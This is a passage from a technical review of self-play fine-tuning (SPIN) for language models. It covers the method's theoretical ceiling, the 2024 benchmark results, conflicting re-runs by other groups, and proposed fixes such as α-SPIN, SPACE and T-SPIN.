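|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 66.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 64.8 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 73.6 | 74.0 |

SPIF scored highest for every model, beating SPACE by 0.4 to 1.0 points. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 88.6% with Qwen3-4B, compared with 86.3% for SPIN, and 40.4% with Mistral-7B, compared with 39.1% for SPIN. Each figure is an average over five runs, but the published tables don't give the spread between runs, so the smaller differences are hard to judge. Li and colleagues also chose SPIF's settings themselves, but ran SPIN with its recommended settings on models it hadn't been tuned for.

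### Is there a ceiling?

Li and colleagues argue that self-play of this kind can't improve a model indefinitely, because the target a method imitates limits what the method can achieve. They cite a six-iteration run on Qwen3-4B in which SPIF's average score levelled off after the third iteration.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but the plateau adds little support. A training signal that faded for any other reason would produce the same curve at any height. The gains from SPIN had almost vanished by iteration 3 in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but a round of DPO on pairs rated by GPT-4 then raised the model's average score from 63.16 to 64.05, so the model could still improve. This doesn't show whether it had reached p_data, but the first theorem suggests a direct test. If the model matches p_data, no new main player can achieve an average loss below 0.693 on fresh pairs, so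 a lower loss would show that the model still differs from its references. Both groups instead infer the limit from benchmark scores, which don't measure that difference.

A perfect match means that the model, sampled at random, answers prompts like those in the dataset correctly as often as the author does. The model can still score higher than the author on a test, for at least two reasons.

First, a developer need not sample at random. In the Bonn example, the correct answer is "no", which the author gives 80% of the time. A model that imitates the author perfectly is also right 80% of the time if it samples at random, but it is right every time if it always gives its most probable answer. This works only if the author's mistakes are occasional. Had the author said "no" only 40% of the time, the model would be wrong every time. Arc, MMLU, HellaSwag and WinoGrande all measure whether the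 model rates the correct option above the others, so a model can gain on them by cancelling out its author's occasional mistakes.

An exact SPIN step with λ below 1 has a similar effect. It overshoots the target by further favoring the answers that the author gives more often than the old model does. This is an error if the aim is to match p_data, but it may help the model answer questions. The convergence theorems address only how well the model matches p_data.

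The second reason is that tests contain questions unlike those in the dataset. A language model has knowledge from pre-training that the writer of the reference answers may lack, and fine-tuning on chat answers may teach it to use that knowledge more reliably. The theorems don't limit how well or badly it performs on prompts outside the dataset.

Imitation can also make a model worse, since SPIN trains it to prefer the reference answer even when its own is better. Li and colleagues think this could affect more than a few prompts, so a model that starts out better in some respect than whoever wrote the references may lose that advantage.

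### Learning what the author was aiming for

Another way to get more from the same data is to treat the reference answers as evidence of what their author values. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by finding the reward that best explains the observed choices. Zeng and colleagues describe an author who chooses answers with a high reward but is penalised for straying from some default behaviour. SPIN's opponent faces the same trade-off, so the same formula gives the probability of each answer the author might write, with the default behaviour in place of the old opponent and a penalty weight β in place of λ. The developer fits the reward to make the reference answers as probable as possible.

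Suppose the default in the Bonn example is an even split and β is 1. The reward that best fits an 80–20 split is then 1.386 higher for "no" than for "yes". A model that optimises this reward under the same penalty just reproduces the 80–20 split. With half the penalty, it answers "no" 94% of the time, as it does after one SPIN step at λ = 0.5. In effect, SPIN with a small λ infers a reward from the references and then optimises it harder than their author did.

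Unlike SPIN, a separate reward model can score new answers to prompts that have no reference. The reward may also capture a general preference, such as one for reading the directions closely, which would help with questions that have no reference answer. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024) learns a reward from human demonstrations and claims that this improves on SFT. Zeng and colleagues add that inverse reinforcement learning can work on a fixed SFT dataset without generating new answers, and they cite work in which it improved task performance while keeping the model's answers varied.

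It is less certain whether such a reward can lead a model past its references. Zeng and colleagues write that reward models and reinforcement learning can guide a model to good answers beyond those in the SFT data, but they are describing rewards learned from preference labels, which add information about which of two answers is better. A reward learned from the references alone adds no new information about quality. It can make the model better than the references' author only where its estimate of the author's aims also holds for answers the author didn't write. Where that estimate is wrong, optimising it harder makes the model worse.

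### What "weak to strong" means here

Chen and colleagues say in their paper's title that self-play fine-tuning turns weak language models into strong ones, and they compare this with boosting, a family of methods from the 1990s that combine many barely accurate classifiers into an accurate one. Boosting relies on correct labels throughout, and SPIN relies on its reference answers in much the same way. The model can become much stronger, but the standard for improvement comes from those answers rather than from the model itself.

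Chen and colleagues' experiments fit this modest reading. A stronger model wrote the references, so a 7-billion-parameter model could improve a great deal without approaching their quality. They compare the trained model with its earlier versions and with other models of similar size, but not with the model that wrote the references. To show that SPIN can surpass its references, an experiment would need to use a dataset whose author is no better than the starting model, and compare the trained model with that author on the same test.

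Despite the comparison with AlphaGo Zero, self-play in SPIN has a ceiling, because its target is fixed. In Go, a stronger opponent raises the level a player must reach to win, and the rules set no upper limit, whereas a stronger opponent in SPIN is only closer to the target. Chen and colleagues propose changing the target during training to get past this ceiling, perhaps even to superhuman performance, but they leave this to future work. Self-play methods that use a judge instead of reference answers are limited by the judge's quality, according to Li and colleagues, because they imitate its preferences.

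## What did the first experiments find, and did later runs agree?

Chen and colleagues reported in January 2024 that four iterations of SPIN raised zephyr-7b-sft-full's average on the six Open LLM Leaderboard tests from 58.14 to 63.16. They used 50,000 prompts from a dataset the model had already been trained on. Another group later ran SPIN four times as a comparison for its own methods. All four runs gained less, and in three of them the average peaked at iteration 2 and then fell.

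### The results of 2024

The table gives the percentage scores for each test. All the models were trained from the same starting model. The DPO model was trained on about 62,000 preference pairs rated by GPT-4.

| Test | Start | One more SFT epoch | DPO | SPIN iteration 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 26.76 | 25.85 | 33.43 | 35.10 | 35.78 | 38.06 | 38.97 |
| TruthfulQA | 43.73 | 44.39 | 55.19 | 49.18 | 55.17 | 54.91 | 54.90 |
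| Arc | 60.41 | 57.76 | 63.65 | 63.40 | 65.19 | 65.96 | 65.87 |
| HellaSwag | 82.85 | 81.69 | 84.44 | 84.38 | 84.96 | 85.41 | 85.54 |
| WinoGrande | 74.19 | 75.77 | 72.61 | 72.69 | 72.30 | 73.56 | 73.72 |
| MMLU | 60.92 | 57.89 | 58.52 | 60.03 | 59.34 | 59.93 | 59.99 |
| Average | 58.14 | 57.23 | 61.31 | 60.80 | 62.12 | 62.97 | 63.16 |

More than half of SPIN's total gain came in iteration 0. It was then half a point behind DPO, but it took the lead in iteration 1 and finished 1.9 points ahead. GSM8K accounts for half of that lead. On TruthfulQA, the two methods ended up level.

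The round of DPO that followed SPIN used the same 62,000 pairs. Chen and colleagues report an average of 64.05 for it, but the six scores printed beside it average 64.74, so at least one number is wrong. The error is most likely in the WinoGrande score, which rises from 73.72 to 78.06 in that row. A score of about 73.9 would give the printed average. Either way, DPO's clearest contribution was another 5 points on TruthfulQA.

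The group also used MT-Bench, in which a strong language model, usually GPT-4, scores answers to open-ended questions out of ten. The model's score rose from a starting 5.94 to 6.46, 6.65 and 6.78 after iterations 0, 1 and 2. Vicuna-13b-v1.5, a chat model nearly twice the size, scored 6.57. The paper's introduction calls SPIN comparable to DPO on MT-Bench, but its table of MT-Bench scores includes no DPO model.

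Four further tests showed little change. Accuracy rose from 45.4% to 47.6% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. On three reasoning tasks from the Big-Bench collection, it rose from 56.15% to 59.36% for causal judgment and from 49.6% to 51.2% for formal fallacies, but fell from 96.0% to 94.4% for sports understanding. The Big-Bench tasks have only 187 to 250 questions each, so each of these changes amounts to four to six answers. The four results are evidence that SPIN did no great damage elsewhere, but not that it improved reasoning.

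### Where the gain comes from

Between the start and iteration 3, the average score on the six leaderboard tests rose by 5.0 points. GSM8K rose by 12.2 points and TruthfulQA by 11.2, which together make up 78% of the combined net gain of 30.1 points. Arc rose by 5.5 and HellaSwag by 2.7, while WinoGrande fell by 0.5 and MMLU by 0.9. The average gain on these four tests was 1.7 points.

GSM8K consists of school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. The model sees five worked examples and then writes out its own solution, and a program extracts the final number. A model can therefore lose marks for getting the arithmetic wrong or for writing a correct answer in a format the program doesn't recognise.

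The starting model's GSM8K score was unusually low. Wang and colleagues measured 37.68% for Mistral-7B, the pretrained model it was built on, and 25.85% for the version after SFT, so SFT had apparently lowered the score by about 12 points. SPIN's final 38.97% is close to the pretrained model's score, so much of the gain may be recovery rather than new mathematical ability.

Results in *Triplets Better Than Pairs* suggest the same thing. Wang and colleagues gave zephyr-7b-sft-full further SFT on all of Ultrachat200k, and its GSM8K score rose from 25.85% to 42.25%. It is more plausible that the training changed how the model sets out its answers or when it stops writing than that general chat dialogues taught it so much arithmetic. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the model scored below 5% before and after training with either SFT or SPIN. Settling the matter would require counting how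 many of the starting model's wrong answers contain the right number.

TruthfulQA asks questions to which many people give a false answer, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The version that Chen and colleagues used measures the probability the model assigns to each answer in a fixed list of true and false ones, without having the model write an answer. The score is the true answers' share of the total probability of the listed answers. If the true answers have a combined probability of 0.03 and the false ones 0.02, the score is 0.6.

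Answer format can't explain a gain on such a test, but style might. True answers tend to be duller and more guarded than popular myths, and many of the reference answers in the paper's examples begin with a disclaimer. A model trained to write guardedly could give the true options more probability without knowing anything new. Copying disclaimers isn't enough, though, because another epoch of SFT on the same dataset added only 0.7 points. DPO, which used other data, added 11.5. SPIN and DPO both lower the probability of rejected answers, and this is probably what raises the score.

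It is unclear whether the model's writing became more truthful. TruthfulQA scores stayed level between iterations 1 and 2, but the iteration 2 model gave the unsupported growth figures for Horsham.

The same example shows SPIN passing on surface style. The name "horsham" is in lower case in the reference answer, although the prompt capitalises it. The starting model also capitalised it. After iteration 0 the model wrote "horsham", "west sussex" and "uk", and it kept using lower case in both later iterations shown. One example can't show how common this is, but the loss rewards any feature that separates the reference answers from the model's own, including missing capitals.

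The gains on Arc and HellaSwag are the best evidence in the 2024 results that SPIN improved something beyond presentation, because these tests only require the model to rate the right option above the wrong ones. Scores on MMLU, the broadest test of knowledge, didn't improve, although SPIN did less harm there than DPO (a loss of 2.4 points) or further SFT (3.0).

### Did SPIN do without a stronger model?

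OpenAI's models wrote the reference answers that Chen and colleagues call human-annotated, although the paper says self-play removes the need for an expert annotator, whether a human or a more advanced model such as GPT-4. Later papers have kept the label. *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2026) describes SPIN as learning from "human-annotated target responses", and Wang and colleagues call the Ultrachat200k answers human-annotated.

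The claim is true in a narrow sense. SPIN doesn't use the stronger model again once the dataset exists, so a developer who already has the data pays only for computing time. But both methods in the comparison relied on OpenAI's models. SPIN used 50,000 answers written by one of them, and DPO used 62,000 pairs rated by another.

The experiment demonstrates something closer to distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. SPIN extracted more from that output than one epoch of SFT had. The result doesn't show that a model can improve this much without a stronger model, or that references written by people would produce the same gain. Human writing varies in length, tone and care, and contains mistakes. The main player might learn mostly to imitate these surface differences, as it seems to have done with the missing capitals.

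### More epochs against a new iteration

Extra epochs in iteration 0 never matched iteration 1, which is Chen and colleagues' main evidence that the model needs fresh answers to train against. A difference in the amount of training doesn't explain the gap. Iteration 1 has 100,000 pairs, so its two epochs take as many updates as four more epochs on the 50,000 pairs of iteration 0, but further epochs on those pairs helped little after the second.

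However, a new iteration both adds new self-generated answers and replaces the older model in the denominator of the log-ratio with the latest one. That replacement resets every margin to zero, so pairs the model had already learned to separate have a strong effect again, even if their answers are old. Half of the pairs in iteration 1 were of this kind.

Chen and colleagues didn't report a control run that updated the model in the denominator of the loss while keeping the old answers. Such a run could separate the effect of that update from the effect of generating new answers, the step that makes SPIN "self-play". Their result supports repeating the whole cycle, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the new answers.

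### Re-runs by a competing group

Wang and colleagues ran plain SPIN as a baseline for SPACE in 2025, and mostly the same group ran it again in 2026 as a baseline for T-SPIN, the method introduced in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*. Both times they used two starting models, Mistral-7B and zephyr-7b-sft-full (Zephyr in the table), and continued to iteration 4. The second row of the table averages their 2025 scores over the six original tests so that they can be compared directly with the 2024 scores.

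| Run | Start | Iteration 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, Zephyr, six tests | 58.14 | 60.80 | 62.12 | 62.97 | 63.16 | not run |
| 2025, Zephyr, same six tests | 57.39 | 59.24 | 60.46 | 61.18 | 60.58 | 60.21 |
| 2025, Zephyr, ten tests | 44.88 | 46.69 | 47.53 | 48.25 | 47.78 | 47.26 |
| 2025, Mistral, ten tests | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| 2026, Zephyr, ten tests | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
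| 2026, Mistral, ten tests | 42.51 | 42.60 | 42.52 | 42.30 | 41.30 | 42.32 |

Using Zephyr and the original six tests, the 2025 run raised the average score by 3.8 points by iteration 2, compared with 4.8 in the original run. The gains were also on much the same tests. TruthfulQA rose by 8.1 points, GSM8K by 10.8 and Arc by 2.3, while MMLU moved by less than a point. This is a reasonable replication of the first three iterations (0 to 2). The later ones don't replicate, since the 2024 average rose slightly in iteration 3 and the 2025 average fell.

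Mistral-7B is a much harder case because it is a pretrained model with no SFT, and Chen and colleagues designed SPIN for a model that has already been through SFT on the same data. SPIN added 0.9 points at best in 2025 and 0.1 in 2026. These runs test whether SPIN can replace SFT, and for this model it can't. In the 2026 comparison, SFT on the full dataset reached 44.17, while SPIN's best was 42.60.

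The averages over ten tests can't be compared with the original ones. In 2025 Wang and colleagues added IFEval (following instructions that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words), BBH (23 hard reasoning tasks), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU). In 2026 they dropped Arc and TruthfulQA, two of the three tests on which SPIN had gained most, and added MATH and MuSR (long reasoning puzzles such as murder mysteries). An average over those tests would show a smaller gain even for the original model.

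Answer format is probably a problem on IFEval too. Zephyr scored 2.76% at the start, compared with 23.63% for Mistral-7B. SFT on chat data is unlikely to have left a model almost unable to follow instructions, so the way Zephyr sets out its answers, or the way the test presents the prompts, probably lowered its score. In the 2026 run, IFEval and GSM8K together accounted for 87% of SPIN's gain at iteration 2. By iteration 4, the average score on the other eight tests was 1.1 points below the starting model's, with losses of 3.3 points on MMLU, 2.9 on MMLU-Pro and 2.7 on GPQA. The overall average was still 2 points higher, entirely because of IFEval and GSM8K, on which the starting model had done suspiciously badly.

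### What differed between the runs

The training settings may explain why the original average never fell, since the lower learning rate and higher λ toward the end limited how much the model could change, and so how much it could get worse. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* reports the same optimiser, batch size and warm-up as the original, but gives no learning rate or λ for SPIN. If Wang and colleagues kept both constant, their later iterations would have changed the model much more than the original ones did. They also trained on 50,000 new answers in each iteration, without adding those from the previous one.

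The evaluation also differed. Five of Zephyr's six starting scores in 2025 are within a point of the original ones, but MMLU is 56.90 instead of 60.92. A different version of the testing software is a more likely cause than the changes to the public copy of the model since 2024, which would probably have moved the other scores too. Chen and colleagues warn that scores differ between versions of the software, but say the trend will stay the same.

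SPIN applies a single loss function to the difference between two log-ratios, one for the reference answer and one for the model's own answer. The SPACE paper instead prints SPIN's loss as the loss on the first log-ratio minus the loss on the second. This is probably a slip in the text, since *Triplets Better Than Pairs* has the correct formula. But if the code followed the printed version, the 2025 runs did not test SPIN.

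The two sets of re-runs don't agree with each other either. For Mistral-7B after iteration 1, the GSM8K score is 32.85% in one and 39.67% in the other. For Zephyr after iteration 4, the IFEval score is 11.75% in one and 22.88% in the other. Both papers used the same tests, so the choice of questions can't explain the differences. Gaps of 7 and 11 points between two runs of one method by nearly the same people are a reason not to read much into any single run. In the 2025 Mistral run, GSM8K alone accounts for almost three-quarters of the decline in the average between iterations 2 and 4, and its score had already fallen and risen before that.

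The two papers are also not fully separate evidence. Their Zephyr scores at iteration 2 are identical to the second decimal on all eight shared tests, even though their iteration 1 scores differ. Two separately trained models would be unlikely to match so exactly, which suggests that both papers report the same iteration 2 model. SPIN peaks at iteration 2 in both papers.

Faulty datasets uploaded with the code were another obstacle to replicating the work in early 2024. Chen and colleagues announced the error on 4 April, eight weeks after releasing the code, but didn't explain what was wrong. Anyone who trained on the downloaded answers in that time used the wrong pairs, so a failure to reproduce SPIN from that period is weak evidence against it. The error doesn't affect Wang and colleagues' results, because they drew their own prompts and generated their own answers, and there is no sign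 that it affected the scores in the 2024 paper.

### The disagreement about further SFT

The most serious conflict is over how well the baseline, further SFT, performs. In the original experiment, one more epoch of SFT lowered Zephyr's average, so SPIN looked like the only way to get more from the data. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Wang and colleagues found that further SFT on the full dataset raised their model's average from 38.56 to 42.01, above SPIN's best of 41.14. Nearly all of this gain came from GSM8K and IFEval, as did SPIN's.

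SFT had four times as many reference answers in that comparison. With the same 50,000 examples, SFT reached 40.65 after two epochs. SPIN was lower in iterations 0 and 1, half a point higher in iteration 2, and level by iteration 4. SPIN's small lead therefore depends on choosing its best iteration by test score, and half a point is well within the variation between runs.

Chen and colleagues ran further SFT for one epoch and Wang and colleagues ran it for two, but that difference seems too small to explain why GSM8K scores fell by 0.9 points in the first case and rose by 16.4 in the second. The learning rate or prompt format could matter more. Until someone runs both versions of SFT under the same conditions, the claim that SPIN improves a model when further SFT doesn't depends on a baseline result that did not replicate.

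Both groups had an interest in the outcome. Wang and colleagues built SPACE and T-SPIN to fix an instability in SPIN, so their argument is stronger if SPIN's performance peaks and then declines. They tried several values of T-SPIN's two constants, and a method usually does better when the people testing it want it to work. The same applies to Chen and colleagues, who adjusted SPIN's settings between iterations but report only one extra epoch of SFT for Zephyr. Wang and colleagues cite two other groups that saw SPIN converge unstably, but each of those groups was also proposing a remedy.

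All of these runs use Mistral-7B, which dates from 2023, or a model derived from it. In Li and colleagues' comparison, SPIN scored within 0.1 points of SFT on the two Qwen3 models from 2025.

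## Why do the gains stall or reverse, and which changes to the loss help?

Researchers have offered three explanations for why SPIN's scores level off or fall. The training signal may vanish as the model's answers approach the reference answers, the reference answers may lose probability even while the loss improves, or the reward used in training may not match the probabilities the model uses to generate answers. Two of the best-known fixes are based on the first explanation, which holds only in special cases. Several modified versions of SPIN score higher in tests run by the groups that designed them. The experiments that change one part at a time mostly favour keeping answers from older models in the training data, which is simpler than developing a new theory of the loss.

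Scores don't always fall. *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* reports four rounds of plain SPIN on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that had already had SFT. The model's average on the six original leaderboard tests rose every round, from 56.28 to 57.13, 57.26, 57.47 and 57.61, with almost two-thirds of the gain coming in the first round. On six harder tests, its average rose from 13.40 to 14.34 after three rounds, then slipped to 14.14 in the fourth. A good explanation therefore has to account for why gains stall in nearly every run but reverse only in some.

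### Does the training signal vanish?

Wang and colleagues designed SPACE because they argue that SPIN's loss becomes meaningless as the model improves, a point they repeat in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*. When the model's answer is identical to the reference answer, the pair has a loss of 0.693 whatever the model's weights are. If every pair were like this, every possible model would have the same loss. Wang and colleagues conclude that training becomes unstable and that performance may collapse.

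The calculation is correct, but it can explain only why the gains stall, not why they reverse. When the two answers in a pair are identical, the loss is constant and its gradient is zero, so training on that pair doesn't change the weights. Any decline has to come from pairs whose answers still differ.

The model's answer and the reference are sometimes identical. One prompt in the SPACE paper quotes a news story and asks which song the singer Liam Payne dedicated to his grandfather. After three rounds of training, the model's answer matches the reference word for word. Longer answers match less closely. When a prompt in the later paper asks for a thank-you card to an organisation that helped in a crisis, the model eventually writes a letter with much the same layout and sentiment as the reference but different wording.

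For such prompts, the most SPIN could achieve is a model whose answers follow the same distribution as the references without matching them one by one. The loss is not constant in that case. As the first convergence theorem implies, any change to the model would then raise the average logistic loss above 0.693. (This is an instance of Jensen's inequality for convex functions.)

In the Bonn example, suppose that the author and the model both answer "no" 80% of the time. Their answers differ in 32% of pairs, half in each direction. If training gave "no" a margin of 1 over "yes", the average loss would rise from 0.693 to 0.732, so minimizing the loss leaves a model that already matches the author unchanged.

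A linear loss, −m, has no such protection. Once the distributions match, its average is 0 for every model, so the argument holds for it. The argument also holds for the incorrect version of SPIN's loss printed in the SPACE paper, because its two terms then cancel on average for any model.

A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. As the two distributions approach each other, the systematic difference between the answers shrinks, but accidental differences within each pair remain. More of each update then comes from accidental wording in the 50,000 training pairs, and fitting that wording could make the model worse. Researchers could test this by comparing the loss on training pairs with the loss on fresh pairs in late iterations.

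Measurements from the later paper suggest that the model's distribution had not matched that of the reference answers when SPIN's scores stopped rising, so the model still had something to learn from the difference. Wang and colleagues tracked the log-probabilities of the reference answers and the model's own answers during training. At iterations 1 and 2, the reference answers had the lower average. If the model had matched the references, the two averages would have been equal at the start of each iteration, and SPIN's loss would then have pushed the references up relative to the model's answers.

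### Reference answers can become less probable

As the worked example of a single pair showed, very different changes can earn the same loss under SPIN. With λ = 0.1, log-ratios of −5 for the reference and −15 for the model's own answer give a loss of 0.313, just as +1 and −9 do, but the reference answer has become about 148 times less likely. (For an answer of 300 tokens, that is a fall of about 1.7% per token, so it need not be obvious in the model's writing.)

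Wang and colleagues found that this happens in real training, during iteration 0 of SPIN. The gap between the two rewards widened as intended, but only because both rewards fell and the reward for the model's own answers fell faster. *Team-Based Self-Play* also reports a decline for its SPIN baseline.

Since probabilities add up to one, any probability that both answers lose must go to other answers. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studied the same effect in DPO, which has the same loss, and called it likelihood displacement. It is benign if the probability goes to answers as good as the preferred one. The paper calls it catastrophic if the probability goes to much worse answers, such as those with the opposite meaning.

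The simplified experiment used prompts that state an opinion and ask whether the model agrees, with a one-token answer. Each model had one epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens, then DPO on a single prompt. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens whose probability rose most were other spellings of "yes".

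This happens because of how a model scores possible next tokens. It represents the text so far as a list of numbers, and each token as its own list of the same length. To score a token, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" shifts the text's list in the direction of the list for "No" minus the list for "Never".

In a made-up example, each word has two numbers, one for how negative it is and one for how ordinary it is. "No" is (1, 0.2), "Never" is (1.5, −0.5) and "Yes" is (−1, 0.2). "No" minus "Never" is (−0.5, 0.7). Adding this difference to the text's list lowers the score of "Never" by 1.10 and the score of "No" by 0.36, but raises the score of "Yes" by 0.64. The score of "No" has risen relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but both have fallen relative to "Yes". Because "Never" is more negative than "No",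 moving away from it means moving away from negative answers in general.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measured how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers are. In two preference datasets, the pairs with the most similar representations contributed most to the displacement. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4% as probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the most similar pairs prevented this more effectively than adding an SFT term to the loss.

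If similar pairs cause displacement, then displacement should get worse in SPIN as the model's answers come to resemble the references. This would explain a late decline better than the vanishing signal does, because nearly identical pairs can push probability toward something else entirely, while identical pairs have no effect on training.

There are two reasons to doubt this. Wang and colleagues measured the fall in the references' reward during iteration 0, but SPIN's average scores still rose in that iteration, so a fall doesn't necessarily make the model worse. SPIN also generates new answers in each iteration, which should correct some of the drift in a way that DPO on a fixed dataset can't. Evidence is still missing on which answers gain probability in SPIN's later iterations.

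### Reward and probability can disagree

SPIN's reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed, but the model generates answers according to their current probability. Suppose the log-probability of a reference answer rises from −300 to −295, while that of the model's own answer falls from −200 to −203. With λ = 0.1, the margin is 0.8, which counts as progress, but the model's own answer is still about 10⁴⁰ times more probable.

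Wang and colleagues examined the training pairs in iteration 1 of SPIN on Zephyr. In nearly half of them, the reference answer had a higher reward than the model's own earlier answer but a lower probability. They regard this as a fault because training for a high reward doesn't guarantee that the model will be more likely to write the reference answer than its earlier one.

A model that matched the references perfectly would still give the reference answer a lower probability than its own about half the time, because both answers would come from the same distribution. The figure of "nearly half" therefore isn't evidence that the model is faulty. Length also affects the comparison. Each extra token lowers the probability of an answer, so a long reference usually has a lower probability than a short reply, whatever their quality.

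A comparison in the SPACE paper tests the explanation more directly. Wang and colleagues adapted SimPO, a preference-training method whose reward is the average log-probability per token, to self-play. This reward contains no older model, so most of the mismatch disappears. The scores still declined, so removing the older model is evidently not enough to keep the gains. On Zephyr, the average over ten tests fell from 45.80 at iteration 1 to 44.76 at iteration 4. On Mistral-7B, the average over nine of the tests fell from 51.5 to 50.5 over the same iterations, returning to its level before self-play. This average omits the tenth test, MMLU-Pro, because its score jumps by more than nine points in the last iteration, which looks like a misprint.

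### Staying near the base model and mixing opponents

Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, proposed α-SPIN, which makes two changes. One is a penalty for moving away from the base model, the model from which the whole process started. In SPIN, the opponent pays a penalty proportional to its KL divergence from the previous model. In α-SPIN, it pays α times that divergence plus 1 − α times its divergence from the base model. The log-ratio reward becomes

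λ × log(p_new(y | x) / (p_old(y | x)^α × p_base(y | x)^(1−α)))

The denominator is a geometric mixture of the two older models. Its normalising constant cancels, as Z(x) did in SPIN's derivation. The formula is the same as SPIN's when α = 1, while setting α = 0 compares the new model with the base model at every iteration.

With the blend, margins no longer return to 0 at the start of each iteration. Suppose the difference between a pair's log-ratios, measured from the base model, has reached 100. At α = 0.95, the next iteration starts with a twentieth of that, or 5, which is a margin of 0.5 at λ = 0.1. Training then pushes less to widen the gap for a pair that the model already separates well. With α below 0.8, the models stayed so close to the base model that they barely improved. Alami and colleagues report results only for α = 0.95.

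The evidence for this penalty is limited to one chart of MT-Bench scores by subject. α-SPIN scores higher than SPIN mainly in the humanities and in science and engineering, and the two score about the same in mathematics, coding and information extraction.

The other change is to mix in rejected answers from an older model, as Chen and colleagues did. Alami and colleagues tested this with α fixed at 0.95, drawing the rejected answers either from the latest model alone or equally from the latest two. The base model was Gemma-2B, and they trained only a small set of added weights. The table gives the average over the six original leaderboard tests.

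| Rejected answers from | Iteration 0 | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model only | 46.63 | 46.57 | 46.69 |
| Latest two models | 46.65 | 47.19 | 47.60 |

This is one of the few experiments that isolate a cause. Both runs used the same number of pairs, so extra data can't explain the difference, and without the mixing the average hardly moved after iteration 0. The runs also provide a rough measure of chance variation, because their settings were the same in iteration 0, when both could draw only on the base model. Their averages differ by only 0.02 there, although their GSM8K scores differ by 1.1 points. The gap in the average at iteration 2 is much larger, at 0.9, but more than half of it comes from GSM8K, and there was only one run of each kind.

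It is less clear why old answers help. They may keep the model from returning to earlier mistakes. They are also probably less similar to the references than the latest answers are, which should reduce displacement if Razin and colleagues are right about its cause.

Alami and colleagues also tried using more than two opponents through fictitious play, an idea from 1951 in which a player trains against the average of all its past opponents. It seemed to help plain SPIN in writing, role play and science, but for α-SPIN the gains were marginal and reasoning got slightly worse. They also trained a generator to write rejected answers from the geometric mixture, so that the answers would match the model in the denominator. Performance fell from iteration 1 onward, which they attribute to the settings of that extra training step.

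### Scoring each answer separately

SPACE replaces the comparison within a pair with two separate judgments. It borrows from noise-contrastive estimation, a statistical technique that learns a distribution by training a classifier to tell real samples from artificial noise. In SPACE, the noise is the model's own output. With equal numbers of reference and self-generated answers, the loss is

log(1 + exp(−r(y))) + log(1 + exp(r(y′)))

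where r is the plain log-ratio, log(p_new/p_old), without λ. The first term falls only if the reference answer becomes more probable, and the second falls only if the model's own answer becomes less probable.

The two cases that had the same loss under SPIN now have different losses. The loss is 0.31 for log-ratios of +1 and −9, and 5.01 for −5 and −15. When y and y′ are identical, the loss is lowest at r = 0, so training holds the probability of that answer where it is instead of ignoring the pair.

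Wang and colleagues prove that the exact minimum of this loss is the distribution of the references, and that a model that reaches it stays there. They present the second result as an advantage over SPIN, but SPIN with the logistic loss has the same property. The first result does distinguish SPACE from SPIN at its usual setting. In the Bonn example, one exact SPACE step takes the model from 50% to the author's 80%. SPIN does the same at λ = 1 but overshoots when λ is small.

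SPACE improved in every iteration. The table shows its averages over ten tests and those of T-SPIN, the method from *Triplets Better Than Pairs*. The two papers use partly different tests, so only rows from the same paper can be compared. The last column gives SPIN's best score in the same paper.

| Method and starting model | Start | Iteration 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | SPIN's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
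| SPACE, Mistral-7B | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 | 49.33 |
| SPACE, Zephyr | 44.88 | 47.42 | 48.06 | 48.46 | 48.69 | 49.00 | 48.25 |
| T-SPIN, Mistral-7B | 42.51 | 42.71 | 43.32 | 43.56 | 44.90 | 45.02 | 42.60 |
| T-SPIN, Zephyr | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 | 41.14 |
| T-SPIN without its third answer, Zephyr | 38.56 | 39.75 | 39.45 | 41.63 | 41.64 | 41.79 | 41.14 |

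On Mistral-7B, SPACE raised all ten scores, with about three-quarters of the gain coming from IFEval, TruthfulQA and GSM8K. It finished 3.1 points above SPIN's best result on that model, but only 0.75 points above SPIN's best on Zephyr, where SPIN did better on TruthfulQA.

The difference between the two starting models suggests that SPACE's advantage comes from its first term, which, like SFT, directly raises the probability of the reference answers. Mistral-7B had never been through SFT, so it had a lot to learn this way, while Zephyr had already trained on the same dataset. The measured rewards partly fit this explanation. On Mistral-7B, the reward for reference answers rose in iteration 0, then stayed near zero for the next two iterations. But the average score still rose by 1.65 points in those two iterations, while only the reward for the model's own answers kept moving steadily. Much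 of that later gain probably came from lowering the probability of the model's own answers.

SPACE's results don't show which of its changes matters. Besides judging the answers separately, it removes λ, so the push against an answer fades after a much smaller change in probability. Once the log-probability of the model's own answer has fallen by 5, the push against it is about 1% of its starting strength in SPACE, but 76% in SPIN at λ = 0.1 if the reference answer's probability hasn't changed. The SPACE paper doesn't include runs of SPIN at λ = 1 or with an added SFT term, which would show how much each change contributes.

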